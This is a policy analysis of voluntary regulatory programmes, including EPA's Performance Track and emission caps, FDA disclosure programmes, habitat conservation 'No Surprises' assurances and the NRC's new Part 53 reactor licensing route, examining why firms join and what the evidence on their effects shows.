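The EPA called Performance Track members top performers, but it never collected the data on non-members needed to show this. The available comparisons are mixed. The agency's inspector general found that 22 of 27 members released less toxic pollution than their industry's average, and 22 of 35 had a better compliance record. But a ranking based on the health risk from toxic releases put 83 of 129 members in the worse half of all reporting facilities. That ranking did not adjust for facility size, so it made large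 plants look worse. The matched pairs showed no significant difference in environmental performance between members and non-members. Members may have been somewhat better than average on some measures, but there is little evidence that they were top performers.

It is harder still to tell whether Performance Track improved its members' environmental performance. The inspector general found that only 2 of 30 members had met all their commitments within three years. The EPA replied that many of these were deliberately ambitious "stretch goals", and that the facilities had met more than half of their individual commitments. That is a fair response to the criticism that members failed, but it does not show that the programme caused their improvements. Members often promised to use less water and energy, which would have saved them money even without the programme. Coglianese and Nash's *Rethinking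 the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, in The Regulatory Review, urges agencies to plan for evaluation when they design a programme.

Doubts about members' performance helped end the programme. Environmental groups objected to relaxed oversight for plants whose pollution had risen, and television and newspaper reports in 2008 repeated the criticism. In December of that year Lisa Jackson, soon to be President Obama's choice to lead the EPA, told the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that Performance Track was "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". She announced the programme's closure in March 2009, citing requests from members of Congress and others. Coglianese and Nash think money was probably another reason, since some EPA staff believed that voluntary programmes took resources from regulation. Members immediately lost their regulatory benefits, which had depended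 on the continued support of the agency's leaders.

### Whether voluntary programmes change behaviour

The evidence from other programmes is only a little more encouraging. In a 2016 narrative review, Coglianese and Nash conclude that a few programmes have produced measurable improvements but that the effects are generally small. They do not combine the results into a single estimate.

The 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals has received the most study. One analysis estimated that it cut members' releases by about 28% in its first three years. Another found that most of its effect came in 1991 and 1992. A third found a benefit in the chemical industry only when it counted two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out anyway under an international treaty. The effect of Climate Wise, an EPA programme on greenhouse gases, lasted two years at most. Plants with ISO 14001 certification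 were out of compliance with the law for only one week less, on average, than other plants.

Defenders of voluntary programmes argue that regulation is often unavailable. Congress has passed little environmental legislation for decades, and the EPA said that many of Performance Track's reported gains were in areas that no rule covered. Daniel Fiorino, who once ran the programme, argued that facilities with strong records "do not require the same level of regulatory oversight as others". If so, even a programme that changes nothing at its members' plants could free inspectors to visit worse ones. But the regulator must choose the right members, and Performance Track could not show it had done so.

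Another reply is that comparing members with non-members may understate a programme's effect. George Wyeth, a writer on environmental agencies, suggested that a programme might also influence facilities that are tempted to join, or that do not want to look much worse than prominent competitors. Non-members would then improve too. Coglianese and Nash accept that this is possible but consider such effects weak at best. Performance Track had so few members that it probably put little pressure on other facilities.

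Voluntary programmes appear to get better results where a binding rule is likely. Before it started 33/50, the EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals involved. Companies in the programme made larger cuts in states with strong environmental groups. Chile has had some success with negotiated agreements that set clear targets and deadlines and penalise companies that miss them. Researchers attribute this partly to the country's relatively strong environmental regulation. These findings suggest that the threat of regulation affects what companies do after joining, as well as whether they join.

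### The trade-off between depth and participation

The three EPA programmes differed greatly in what they asked of companies.

| Programme | What entry required | What participants received | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | A letter promising reductions | A certificate and public recognition | Nearly 1,300 companies |
| Performance Track | A 29-page application, a management system and commitments beyond the law | Publicity and modest regulatory relief | 547 facilities at its close |
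| Project XL | A negotiated agreement and a regulation for the site | Waivers of existing rules | About 50 organisations |

These figures fit the participation paradox described earlier. The programme that was easiest to join also required little proof. According to one evaluation, up to 40% of the companies in 33/50 received certificates although the EPA could not quantify the reductions they had promised. The agency did not check whether individual companies made those reductions.

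Coglianese and Nash found a similar pattern when they rated 29 EPA programmes for difficulty of entry and size of benefits. SunWise, which sent members information about sun protection, had about 13,000 members. Sustainable Futures, which required days of training and offered faster treatment under chemical safety rules, had eight. The comparison is rough because the programmes targeted very different groups and the researchers could not adjust for how many organisations were eligible for each.

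Politics helps explain why regulators do not combine large rewards with easy entry. When the EPA proposed more benefits for Performance Track members in 2005, environmental groups objected that the entry criteria were too weak to justify them. The agency eventually added only modest benefits. Critics hold a regulator responsible for the later conduct of companies it rewards, so the regulator has good reason to demand more before rewarding them.

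A demanding programme can still grow. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, inspects sites before admitting them to its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt members from routine inspections. Membership rose from 542 sites in 2000 to 1,588 in 2013, after the agency set recruitment targets for its regional offices. But GAO found in 2009 that 12% of member sites had an injury or illness rate above their industry's average, which suggests that some of the growth may have come from lowering standards.

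Much of Project XL's entry cost came from unclear criteria and slow approvals, which did nothing for the environment, so cutting that cost seems a better way to ease the trade-off. Suppose relief from existing rules is worth $1.0m to a plant and getting an agreement costs $0.35m. Leaving aside the other terms in the inequality, the regulator can ask for extra pollution control costing up to $0.65m before the plant declines. If clearer criteria and faster decisions reduce the entry cost to $0.1m, the regulator can ask for up to $0.9m. Alternatively, it can leave its demands unchanged and attract plants that have less to gain.

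## Fear of disclosure: two voluntary information programmes at the FDA

Fear of government scrutiny, which set non-applicants apart in the Performance Track survey, should matter even more when a programme mainly involves sharing information. The FDA has run two such programmes. Under one, medical device makers can let outsiders appraise how well their factories work. Under the other, drug companies could share early genetic research.

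Each of the four audiences for disclosed information can harm a company in a different way. Enforcers may open an inspection or impose new requirements. Litigants may use a document against the company in court. Rivals may learn about its methods or plans, and the public, including customers and the press, may think less of it. Protecting a company from one audience can leave it exposed to the other three, which is also a concern when companies negotiate confidentiality terms for government tests of AI models.

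### Outside appraisals of device makers

The FDA and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a public-private partnership, began the Voluntary Improvement Program as a pilot in January 2018, and the FDA later made it permanent. According to MDIC's *Case for Quality Voluntary Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot Program Results*, a team of at least two appraisers visited each site for up to five working days. They interviewed and observed the staff who did the work, read some documents, and then compared the site's practices in 11 areas, such as planning and version control, with a general model of good management.

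The company pays for the appraisal and gets an account of its strengths and weaknesses, but no rating or certificate. The appraisers don't check whether the site obeys the law. The company normally repeats the appraisal every year and meets the lead appraiser each quarter in between to review progress.

FDA's *Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2023), the final guidance on the programme, sets out who receives the appraisal results. ISACA, the professional association that administers the appraisals, keeps the details. The FDA receives a summary score for each practice area, with the company's name and location, and pooled data without names. This contradicts FDAnews' *Continuous Improvement — Not Just Compliance — is Target for FDA’s Case for Quality*, which reported that the agency saw only the pooled data.

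In return, the FDA aims to review some manufacturing changes in 10 days instead of 30, and transfers of production to another participating site in 25 days instead of up to 180. Both targets depend on the agency's resources. The targets apply to high-risk devices and some devices for rare conditions, so a company that sells only 510(k) devices gains nothing from them. ISACA advertises reviews that are 75–90% faster, though it has an interest in promoting the programme.

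The other main benefit weakened when the pilot ended. During the pilot, the FDA agreed to skip routine inspections of participating sites, but under the final guidance it only "may consider" appraisal results when planning inspections. Companies also could not be sure of getting the faster reviews. The manufacturer W. L. Gore told the FDA that one reviewer had refused the shorter application form during the pilot, while another had accepted it for a similar change. Both problems lower s.

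### The request for protection in lawsuits

The FDA published draft guidance for comment in May 2022. The BRIDGE Coalition, a group of device makers, objected that appraisal results could surface in product liability suits. *Stakeholders seek tweaks to FDA's voluntary improvement program guidance* (Craven, 2022) reports that the coalition asked for a statement that taking part was not an admission of liability, and for a limit on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which one side can demand documents from the other.

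The coalition wanted terms like those that already covered medical device reports, in which makers tell the FDA about injuries and malfunctions. *Stakeholders see disclosure risk in FDA's voluntary improvement program* (McCarty, 2022) describes the discovery provision as critical if device makers were to take part.

Suppose a heart valve fails, the patient sues, and the factory had received a low score for tracking defects in an appraisal two years earlier. The score would not prove that the company had broken any rule, but the patient's lawyer could argue that managers knew of a weakness and failed to fix it. A competitor that had declined the appraisal would have no such document.

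The final guidance contains neither protection. The FDA had responded to comments in a notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (July 2023), promising to clarify the programme's benefits and its own role but not mentioning lawsuits. RAPS's *FDA’s final guidance clarifies participation in medical device Voluntary Improvement Program* notes that the agency removed a line about appraisers not collecting data during their visits. That revision may even have increased the concern.

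The FDA probably could not have solved the problem in this document anyway. Its guidance "does not establish any rights for any person", so a judge would not have been bound by a limit on discovery that appeared only there. Reliable protection would need a firmer legal basis, such as a statute.

### Who took part

The pilot was popular at first. The FDA had planned for no more than nine participants, but 13 had enrolled 17 facilities by the first quarterly update, according to RAPS. By June 2019, 23 manufacturers had enrolled 51 sites, of which 46 were still active. FDAnews later counted 107 facilities from 24 companies, roughly a quarter of the 400 or so sites the FDA had expected each year. The uptake rate can't be calculated because nobody has published the number of eligible sites.

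The number of sites doubled between the last two counts, while the number of companies rose by one. Unless many companies left and others replaced them, nearly all the growth came from existing members enrolling more of their factories. Those companies evidently found the risk of lawsuits tolerable, though it was the same for them as for everyone else. The companies that never joined may have judged the risk differently, but nobody has surveyed them on this.

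Members had some worries about disclosure too. Contracts, non-disclosure agreements and legal reviews could delay an appraisal by 30 days. Staff at first prepared as if for an inspection, and appraisers needed about a day to win their trust. The CMMI Institute, the part of ISACA that ran the appraisals, assured potential recruits in a brochure that "there is no downside to participating".

Other explanations have at least as much support. None of the five sites that had left by June 2019 gave disclosure as a reason. One had been acquired, one prioritised a different audit programme that it needed for its markets, one had unexpected business demands, one kept postponing its appraisal, and one saw too little value in the benefits. RAPS reported that cost had led some early participants to drop out. The BRIDGE Coalition also complained that the programme would have limited effect if its rewards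 excluded 510(k) devices.

A related FDA pilot, which aimed to identify the features of a high-risk device that matter most for quality, did much worse. Citeline's *Case For Quality Belly-Flop* reports that no company had enrolled after ten months. An FDA official suggested that the agency was running too many pilots at once.

### Exploratory genetic data on drugs

The second programme dealt with pharmacogenomics, the use of genetic tests to predict how patients will respond to a drug. In the early 2000s many large drug companies saw this research as a threat. If a test could identify patients whom a drug would not help, the FDA might restrict the drug to everyone else, and the company would lose sales. The early results were also unreliable, so the FDA could make new demands of a company because of a pattern that later turned out to be chance.

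The FDA's *Pharmacogenomic Data Submissions* (2005) acknowledged that companies had been reluctant even to begin pharmacogenomic testing during drug development because they did not know how the agency would use the data. Fear of disclosure was therefore preventing research as well as keeping results private.

The FDA responded by separating required data from voluntary data. A company had to submit genetic results if, for example, it used them to choose patients for a trial or wanted to put them on the drug's label. It could choose whether to submit exploratory results that did not yet have an established meaning. The agency created a channel for these called Voluntary Genomic Data Submissions, which it proposed in 2003 and confirmed in the 2005 guidance.

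To protect companies that submitted data voluntarily, the FDA promised not to use the data "for regulatory decision making" and assigned their review to a new Interdisciplinary Pharmacogenomics Review Group, separate from the staff who decided on drug applications. The companies could also meet the agency's genetics experts informally and get their comments.

The separation was incomplete. According to FDA's *Interdisciplinary Pharmacogenomics Review Group (IPRG)*, the group also advised ordinary review staff about required genetic data when they asked. An expert who had seen a company's voluntary data might therefore later advise on the same drug. The promise covered how the FDA used the data, but the expert might still remember them.

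Companies seem to have become less worried with experience. Pink Sheet's *Comfort Level Rising With Voluntary Genomic Data Submission* reports that, three years after the programme began, the FDA's associate director for genomics thought companies were more confident that the agency could keep the two kinds of review separate. He was judging his own programme, but his view fits the idea that companies wait to see how a regulator treats the first participants.

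Use still remained low. The FDA missed its target of 20 submissions a year in the early years. By March 2023 it had received "over 50" in total, according to Pink Sheet's *A Milestone Moment For Pharmacogenomics*. That is an average of fewer than three a year since 2003. The agency then published a new draft guidance that left the channel out and announced plans to end the channel, citing falling use and other ways to discuss genetic markers with its staff. The FDA's page for the older guidance, *Pharmacogenomic Data Submissions* (2005), lists it as final.

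Distrust cannot easily explain the later decline. Over those 20 years drug companies came to see targeted medicines as an opportunity, and they had other routes to the FDA's experts. The promise that voluntary submissions would not influence the FDA's decisions made the channel safe, but it also made the channel of little use to a company that wants a genetic test on its label, because that company must submit the data formally.

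The 2023 draft gave companies a different reason for concern. Pfizer and an industry working group objected that it would greatly increase the number of genetic studies companies had to submit, RAPS reports. The FDA has said the voluntary channel helped it learn about genetic research and practise analysing the data. A company could reasonably worry that sharing data voluntarily helps the regulator learn what to demand later.

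### Which protection addressed which audience

| Audience | Voluntary Improvement Program | Voluntary genomic data |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcers | Partial: appraisers do not look for violations, but the FDA keeps all its powers | Strong: a separate review group and a promise not to use the data in regulatory decisions |
| Litigants | None, despite the coalition's request | None from either protection |
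| Rivals | Substantial: ISACA keeps the details, and the pooled data carry no names | None from either protection |
| The public | Partial: appraisers issue no rating or certificate | None from either protection |

The protections for genomic data restricted only the FDA's own conduct. They addressed the companies' main fear, but companies had to rely on general law, such as trade secret rules, for protection from the other audiences.

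The device programme took more care to keep information from competitors. During the pilot, large manufacturers lent trained employees to appraisal teams at other companies, but only where the two companies did not compete. The programme's weak point was litigation. Whatever the FDA and ISACA promise about their own behaviour, a court can order a company to hand over its own copy of an appraisal, even if the FDA's copy does not name the company.

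### The cost of secrecy

A regulator can't easily act on protected information that reveals a danger. Suppose a voluntary submission had suggested that a drug already on sale caused liver damage in patients with a certain gene variant. The FDA's promise would have stopped it from restricting the drug on that evidence. It could have urged the company to investigate, or waited for data that the law required the company to submit.

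The FDA argued that it gave up very little, because exploratory results were not reliable enough to support a decision anyway. The promise did not cover well-established markers. The argument is convincing for a single early experiment but less so as evidence accumulates, and the agency itself expected the line between exploratory and established tests to move.

The device programme gives the FDA more freedom to act. Companies must still report safety problems and recalls as the law requires. If a problem emerges, the agency intends to work with the company on a solution first. If progress is too slow, or the problem leads to a serious injury or death, the agency can limit the company's benefits or recommend removing it from the programme. It can also take enforcement action at any time. This protects patients better than a promise not to use the disclosed information would, but it gives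 companies less reason to be frank.

Secrecy also harms buyers. When the FDA launched its wider quality initiative in 2011, one problem it wanted to solve was the lack of comparative data that would let the market reward better manufacturers. The appraisals produce such data, but hospitals cannot see it.

The National Center for Health Research, a think tank that takes no money from the makers of products it studies, opposed the device programme in *NCHR Comments on Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2022). It argued that appraisers have a conflict of interest because they need to please the companies that pay them. It also objected that the draft contained no penalties for inaccurate information, and that the companies most in need of improvement would be the least likely to join.

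The FDA's final guidance addresses some of these concerns. ISACA has certification procedures meant to prevent conflicts of interest, and a company that gives false or misleading information can lose its benefits or be removed from the programme. The agency can still inspect any site. But the concern about who joins remains, and the eligibility rules reinforce it, because they exclude facilities with the FDA's most serious inspection result until they have corrected the problems. The programme can therefore improve fairly good factories, but inspectors still have to deal with the worst ones.

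Even anonymous data can help with problems that many companies share. The pilot's pooled scores showed that manufacturers' systems for correcting faults were often designed more to demonstrate compliance than to solve problems, and MDIC began a joint project in 2018 to improve them. No one needed to know which companies had scored badly. But a danger at one factory can't be fixed until someone identifies the factory.

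A regulator that promises not to act on the information companies share can make an exception for serious harm, but the exception weakens the protection for the companies whose information matters most. Suppose 100 companies hold unpublished safety data, and ten of the data sets reveal a serious danger. With full protection, 60 companies might share their data, including six of those ten, and the regulator would learn of six dangers it could not act on without breaking its promise. With the exception, 50 companies might still share, but perhaps only two of the ten. The regulator could act on those two dangers but would not know about the other eight.

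## Fear of being locked in: plantwide emission limits and habitat conservation plans

Companies also worry that a regulator will demand more once they have committed themselves. Two American permits assign that risk to different parties. A plantwide applicability limit caps a factory's total emissions of one pollutant, and the company bears most of the risk that the regulator will tighten the cap. A habitat conservation plan lets a landowner harm some protected animals in return for conservation measures. Since 1994 the government has promised not to ask these landowners for more if the measures prove inadequate.

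### How a plantwide limit works

Under the US Clean Air Act, a large factory must go through a permitting process called New Source Review before it makes a change that would significantly increase its emissions. Getting the permit can take up to 18 months. The company must use the best available pollution controls and show that the surrounding air will still meet national standards. Where the air already fails those standards, the company must meet even stricter control requirements and offset the increase with emission cuts elsewhere. Companies must also check whether each smaller project needs a permit.

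In 2002 the EPA offered large factories the alternative of an annual emissions cap, like those some plants had negotiated under Project XL. A plant that stays under its cap avoids the federal review, although it may still need a simpler permit for smaller changes.

The limit starts from what the plant has actually emitted. The company picks any 24 consecutive months from the previous ten years (five for power plants) and calculates the plant's average annual emissions over that period. In the 2002 rule, the EPA gave the example of a hypothetical factory whose four older units had emitted 260 tons of organic vapours a year. The EPA subtracted 20 tons for a unit the company had since dismantled and added 100 tons, which is what a newer unit could emit at full capacity. It then added 25 tons, the increase that would normally count as significant, to reach a cap of 365 tons.

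The factory's four remaining units could emit up to 580 tons. Without a cap, the company could in principle have used some of the other 215 tons by running its existing equipment harder. Under a cap, it would give up that option in exchange for freedom to change the equipment.

The cap lasts ten years. The EPA considered five but decided that setting a cap was too complex to repeat so often. A study it had commissioned also suggested that ten years would cover the normal business cycle in most industries.

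Monitoring is stricter than under an ordinary permit, which may require only proof that a unit stays below its limit. Under a cap, the company must calculate each unit's emissions in tons every month and add up the last 12 months. It can use continuous monitors, calculations from the solvents it buys, or standard emission factors, among other methods. Under the federal regulations (eCFR), when a monitor fails, the company must count the unit's maximum possible emissions unless its permit provides another method. If the monitoring system does not meet the rule's requirements, the whole cap is invalid.

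A cap is easier to lower than to raise. To raise it, the company must show that it could not stay under the cap even with the best controls on its larger existing units. The new equipment must also go through the full federal review. The regulator, usually a state agency, may lower the cap during the ten years to reflect new rules or prevent a breach of air quality standards.

### Renewal and expiry

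When the company applies to renew, the regulator recalculates the plant's baseline. If the new baseline plus the 25-ton margin is at least 80% of the old cap, which would be 292 tons for the imaginary factory, the regulator may keep the cap. Suppose the company has installed cleaner equipment and its new baseline is 200 tons. Adding the margin gives 225 tons, or 62% of the cap, so the regulator may cut the cap to 225. The company can argue for a higher figure, but the regulator decides.

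This could penalise the companies that do most to reduce pollution. Before 2002 the EPA had tested caps in pilot projects, six of which it reviewed. None of the plants had exceeded its cap, and several had cut their emissions well below it to make room for later expansion. One company had agreed to cut emissions by 54% in return for its cap. Further improvements and a fall in business then brought its emissions down to 10% of their original level. Renewal would have lowered the cap to match, so the company gave it up.

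The EPA wrote the 80% test and gave the regulator discretion partly in response to this case. A company can also usually choose its two busiest consecutive years from the past decade as its baseline, so a recession just before renewal need not reduce its cap.

If the company lets the cap expire, it proposes how to divide the total among its units, and ordinary review applies to later changes. The lock-in is still partly permanent, because the company does not recover the room to emit that it gave up at the start. The imaginary factory's units would still have limits adding up to 365 tons, and loosening any of them would count as a change that might need federal review.

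### Why few plants have a cap

About 70 plants in 20 states and the District of Columbia had obtained caps by February 2019, according to a draft memo from a senior EPA official, *Guidance on Plantwide Applicability Limitation Provisions Under the New Source Review Regulations* (Idsal, 2020). They included refineries, paper mills, chip factories and landfills. The count came from an informal survey of EPA regional offices, which did not estimate how many plants were eligible, so it gives no uptake rate. But the EPA thought companies' concerns had held back wider use, and *EPA Issues New Air Guidance on Plantwide Applicability Limits*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes "scant use".

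The EPA wrote the memo to answer those concerns and issued a final version in August 2020.

| What companies feared | The EPA's answer | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator will reopen the permit and lower the cap | It knew of no case in which this had happened over air quality | A cut that the regulator finds necessary for air quality |
| Renewal will automatically lower the cap to current emissions | No cut is automatic, and the new cap should at least include a reasonable margin | A lower cap if the recalculated figure is below 80% of the old one |
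| After expiry, the regulator will divide the cap badly | Regulators should usually accept the company's proposal | The regulator has the final decision |
| The company will have to buy costly monitors | It can propose the method that best fits its existing systems | Upgrades where existing systems cannot measure total tons |

Foley & Lardner's *U.S. EPA Addresses Key Questions on Plantwide Applicability Limit (PAL) Permits* reports that the final guidance kept the main assurances. The law firm helped the EPA with the guidance and obtains caps for clients, so it had reason to present the result favourably.

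These answers describe how the EPA expects regulators to behave, but they do not change the rule. A company deciding in 2020 would face renewal in about 2030, probably under different officials. The EPA's best argument is that states can tighten the limits on any plant, with or without a cap, so some of what companies feared could happen even if they declined one.

The renewal record also suggests the fear was exaggerated. About 12 caps had been renewed by 2019, and only one had expired. But the survey did not report whether the renewed caps were lower, and the companies that joined were probably those least worried about renewal.

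The difficulty of applying for a cap, and doubt about whether the state will grant it, may matter as much as the fear of being locked in. Seyfarth Shaw's *EPA Publishes Guidance On Plantwide Applicability Limitation Provisions Under The NSR Rules* (2020), another law firm's note, says industry found the process formidable because state agencies had little experience with caps and were reluctant to take a "leap of faith". Most states also had to adopt the new rules before they could offer caps, so their plants had fewer years to apply.

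No later national count seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the guidance attracted more plants. The default route may be getting easier, which would make a cap less attractive. In May 2026 the EPA proposed letting companies build the parts of a project that do not emit pollution before they have a permit (SBA Office of Advocacy, *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations*, 2026). Two months later a federal appeals court rejected environmental groups' challenge to the EPA's rules for deciding which changes trigger review (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*), but it left room for lawsuits over individual cases (Guillén, *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*, 2026).

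### How one renewal can cancel ten years of savings

Suppose a cap would save a company $200,000 a year in permit work and delays, or $2m over ten years. If the regulator tightens the cap at renewal, the company would lose $5m, either by paying for new controls or by giving up an expansion. Assume letting the cap expire would cost at least as much.

| Chance of a tighter cap | Expected loss | Savings minus expected loss |
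|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1m | +$1m |
| 40% | $2m | $0 |
| 60% | $3m | −$1m |

A 40% chance of a tighter cap cancels the savings. If extra monitoring costs $50,000 a year, the savings fall to $1.5m and a 30% chance cancels them. Discounting raises the break-even chance, because the savings begin at once and the loss comes after ten years. At a 7% discount rate and without the monitoring cost, that chance rises from 40% to about 55%.

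The result depends heavily on a probability that the company can only guess. If the EPA issued guidance that led the company to put the chance at 20% rather than 40%, the cap would become worth $1m without any change in the rule, but a company that doubted the guidance would still decline.

### Habitat conservation plans and the "No Surprises" promise

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 prohibits killing or harming protected animals. The ban can extend to destroying habitat if this injures or kills the animals, for example by preventing them from breeding. A landowner may therefore be unable to log a forest where a protected owl lives. In 1982 Congress created an exception. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Habitat Conservation Plans and "No Surprises" Assurances* explains that a landowner can get a permit for harm incidental to an otherwise lawful activity. The application must include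 a habitat conservation plan, under which the landowner might set aside part of the land or pay to protect habitat elsewhere.

Critics dispute that these plans are voluntary. *HCPs Are Legal Requirements, Not Voluntary "Deals"*, testimony to the US Senate, stresses that the law requires a plan from anyone seeking permission to harm protected species. That is true, but a landowner can still choose not to seek permission. The default is then to leave the habitat alone and lose some use of the land, or to break the law and hope that nobody notices.

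The Fish and Wildlife Service approved only 11 plans between 1982 and 1991. A landowner could spend years negotiating one and then face new demands if the species continued to decline. In 1994 the government responded with the "No Surprises" policy. For species covered by a permit, the government promised "no additional land use restrictions or financial compensation", even if unforeseen circumstances arose. The Service made the policy a formal rule in February 1998.

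By September 30, 1998, the government had issued 243 permits covering about 6.5 million acres, and landowners were preparing about 200 more plans, according to *Endangered Species Program*, an archived Fish and Wildlife Service page. The earlier figure is for plans and the later one is for permits, but that difference cannot explain such a large increase.

### Whether the promise caused the rise

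The timing is consistent with the promise having caused the rise, and the promise addressed a burden that landowners had good reason to fear. Supporters also point to several large plans that landowners probably would not have negotiated without it. But the two counts are almost seven years apart, and the promise came more than two years after the first, so the counts can't show how much of the rise happened before the promise.

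The default route was also becoming more costly. The government listed the northern spotted owl as threatened in 1990, which restricted logging in the Pacific Northwest. It listed the coastal California gnatcatcher in 1993, which affected builders in southern California. Stricter enforcement made it riskier to ignore the law, and in 1995 the Supreme Court upheld the rule that destroying habitat can count as harm. Each change would have made a permit more valuable even without a promise about the future.

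The location of the permits gives some support to this explanation. The promise applied nationwide, but the pressure from the owl and the gnatcatcher was concentrated on the Pacific coast. The Fish and Wildlife Service's Region 1, which then included California, Oregon and Washington, had 79 permits covering about 80% of the total area under permit. Region 2, in the Southwest, had more permits (98), but they averaged about 6,800 acres each, compared with 66,000 in Region 1. The promise may still have had an effect, since owners of large forests and building sites also had the most to lose from later demands.

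Defenders of Wildlife, which campaigns for stronger protection, also treats the default as important. Its *New Research Paper Finds Gaps in ESA Habitat Conservation Plan Program* warns that a Trump administration proposal to drop the rule on habitat destruction would remove a key incentive for making these plans. If landowners could clear habitat without a permit, a promise about the permit's terms would matter little to them.

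Entering a habitat conservation plan probably became easier too. Regional plans let many landowners share the work of one agreement, and in 1996 the government published a handbook on how to prepare a plan.

The government may also have become keener to make deals. The legal scholar Jason Johnston argues that the Congress elected in 1994 posed a credible threat to strict uniform environmental rules, and that regulators could get more by negotiating site by site. Regulators may therefore have offered better terms for fear of weaker rules, whereas firms in the cases described earlier joined voluntary programmes to avoid stricter ones.

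A court case provided a partial test in 2004, when a federal judge suspended the use of the promise in new permits. CP&DR, a publication on planning in California, reports that the Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan for western Riverside County without it that June. The plan covered 1 million acres and 146 species, so even a very large plan could go ahead without the promise. But the county had negotiated the plan while the promise was standard, and federal officials could add the promise later. Soon after the approval, the agency's director ordered staff to stop issuing such permits, so it is unknown how many other landowners would have accepted them.

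The promise probably contributed to the rise, especially for large landowners making long commitments, but the evidence does not show how much. It may have worked only because the default was burdensome, since a landowner who expects no trouble from the law has no reason to negotiate a plan, however secure its terms.

### The objection from conservation biologists

Conservation biologists objected that a plan locks in today's understanding of a species for decades. Suppose a builder sets aside 400 acres for a rare bird, and ten years later research shows that the bird needs 500. The promise prevents the government from asking the builder for the other 100. At $20,000 an acre, the government would have to spend $2m to buy them. The builder is protected from this risk, but if the government doesn't have the money, the bird is left with too little habitat.

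Defenders of the policy reply that the rules became more flexible. The 1998 rule separated changed circumstances, which the parties can reasonably anticipate, from unforeseen ones. For example, a plan for a dry forest can state what the landowner will do after a fire, and the landowner must then do it. In 2000 the government added guidance on monitoring and adjusting plans as results come in. A December 2004 rule lets the government revoke a permit if continuing the activity would appreciably reduce a species' chances of survival and recovery and nobody has fixed the problem.

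This meets only part of the objection. A plan can prepare for a fire, but not for discoveries that nobody expects. Monitoring may reveal that a species is declining, but this helps only if the plan requires someone to respond or the government can pay for a response. Defenders of Wildlife also reports that a study of more than 600 plans found missing documents and inconsistent conservation measures, so some plans may not provide even the protection the rules require.

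The promise looks better if the alternative is no plan. A landowner who fears open-ended demands may leave the bird's habitat unmanaged, or clear it before the bird arrives. A fixed set of measures that protects 400 acres is then an improvement, even if 500 would be better. But if the landowner would have made a plan anyway, the regulator gives up flexibility and gets nothing in return.

### Whether regulators should bind themselves

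Johnston describes the general problem as one of commitment. Firms will not agree to reduce environmental harm now if they expect the regulator to demand more later. The official who makes the agreement probably won't be in charge by then, so a sincere assurance may not be enough. The EPA's guidance on caps has this weakness. "No Surprises" is stronger because it became a formal rule and part of each permit, but the 2004 ruling showed that a court can suspend even that kind of promise.

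One solution is to make the agreements enforceable as contracts, so that the government has to pay damages if it breaks them. Johnston points out that this works only if the legislature will provide the money. An agency that expected to pay damages might also make fewer promises, or demand more at the start to protect itself.

Regulators also have good reasons to keep some freedom to adjust limits. When the EPA was designing its emission caps, it considered that a plant might cut pollution early, keep the same cap for decades and then increase its pollution again without exceeding the cap. It therefore wanted each cap to stay reasonably close to the plant's actual emissions. A guaranteed cap would have attracted more companies, but it might have led to dirtier air in later years.

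Binding agreements negotiated locally can also leave out national environmental groups, which may know more about a species or represent people elsewhere who care about it. Johnston suggests letting these groups join the negotiations if they give up the right to challenge the agreement later. That would give landowners more certainty, but a group would have to decide whether to give up its right to sue before anyone knew how well the plan would work.

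## A new optional licence for nuclear reactors

States and factories hesitated over emissions caps because so few existed. American nuclear developers have even less precedent for Part 53, a new set of rules for licensing reactors. They have been able to apply under it since April 29, 2026, but nobody has yet obtained a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, offers Part 53 as an alternative to two older routes.

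### The older routes and the reactors they suit

Under Part 50, which dates from 1956, a company first applies for a construction permit based on a preliminary design, then for an operating licence once it has settled the details. This suits a company that is still changing its design, but the company may build most of a plant before knowing whether it will be allowed to run it. Part 52, added in 1989, offers a combined licence to build and operate a plant. The company gets the main approval before construction, but it must finish more of the design first and has less room to change it afterwards.

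Both routes developed around large light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Many newer designs work differently. The Danish company Saltfoss, for example, plans to put molten-salt reactors on barges. World Nuclear News' *Saltfoss targets US licensing for floating power plant* (2026) explains that the reactor runs near atmospheric pressure and that its fuel salt solidifies below about 500°C, trapping the radioactive material. Rules about keeping high-pressure water around a core make little sense for this design. Under the older routes, the designer must request an exemption from each rule that does not fit and persuade the NRC that the reactor is safe without following that rule.

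The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis that favours faster licensing, compares the older rules to a law requiring every vehicle to have four wheels, which would exclude motorcycles. The mismatch affects much of the industry. Exchange Monitor's *Aspiring developers of advanced reactors line up to seek NRC approval* lists 32 projects in talks with the agency around July 2025. At least 17 were gas-cooled, molten-salt or sodium-cooled reactors, and eight were light-water designs.

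In a law signed in January 2019, Congress had already required the NRC to write a framework "for optional use" by the end of 2027 that would work for many kinds of reactor.

### What Part 53 asks of an applicant

An applicant under Part 53 works out what could go wrong at its plant, defines the safety functions that protect the public, and shows that the design performs them with enough margin. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains the one fixed limit. In the accidents that the design must withstand, a person at the edge of the exclusion area around the plant may receive no more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) in two hours. For other events, the applicant must show that the overall risk is acceptable, using risk measures that the NRC accepts.

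The main tool for this is probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is and how much harm it would do. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in 100 years of operation, its backup fails to start one time in 1,000, and the natural flow of heat out of the reactor is too weak one time in 100. If these failures are independent, all three would coincide once in 10 million years. The assessment adds up the risks from many such chains.

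Part 50 is more mechanical. Its "single failure criterion" requires a designer to assume that a component fails, however unlikely that is, and show that the plant can still perform its safety functions. *Part 53*, the NRC's guide to the new rule, confirms that the rule has no such criterion. The rule also omits Part 50's general design criteria and the separate study of a large aircraft hitting the plant. Applicants under Part 53 still cannot rely on a single piece of equipment, human action or procedure to deal with the wider set of events.

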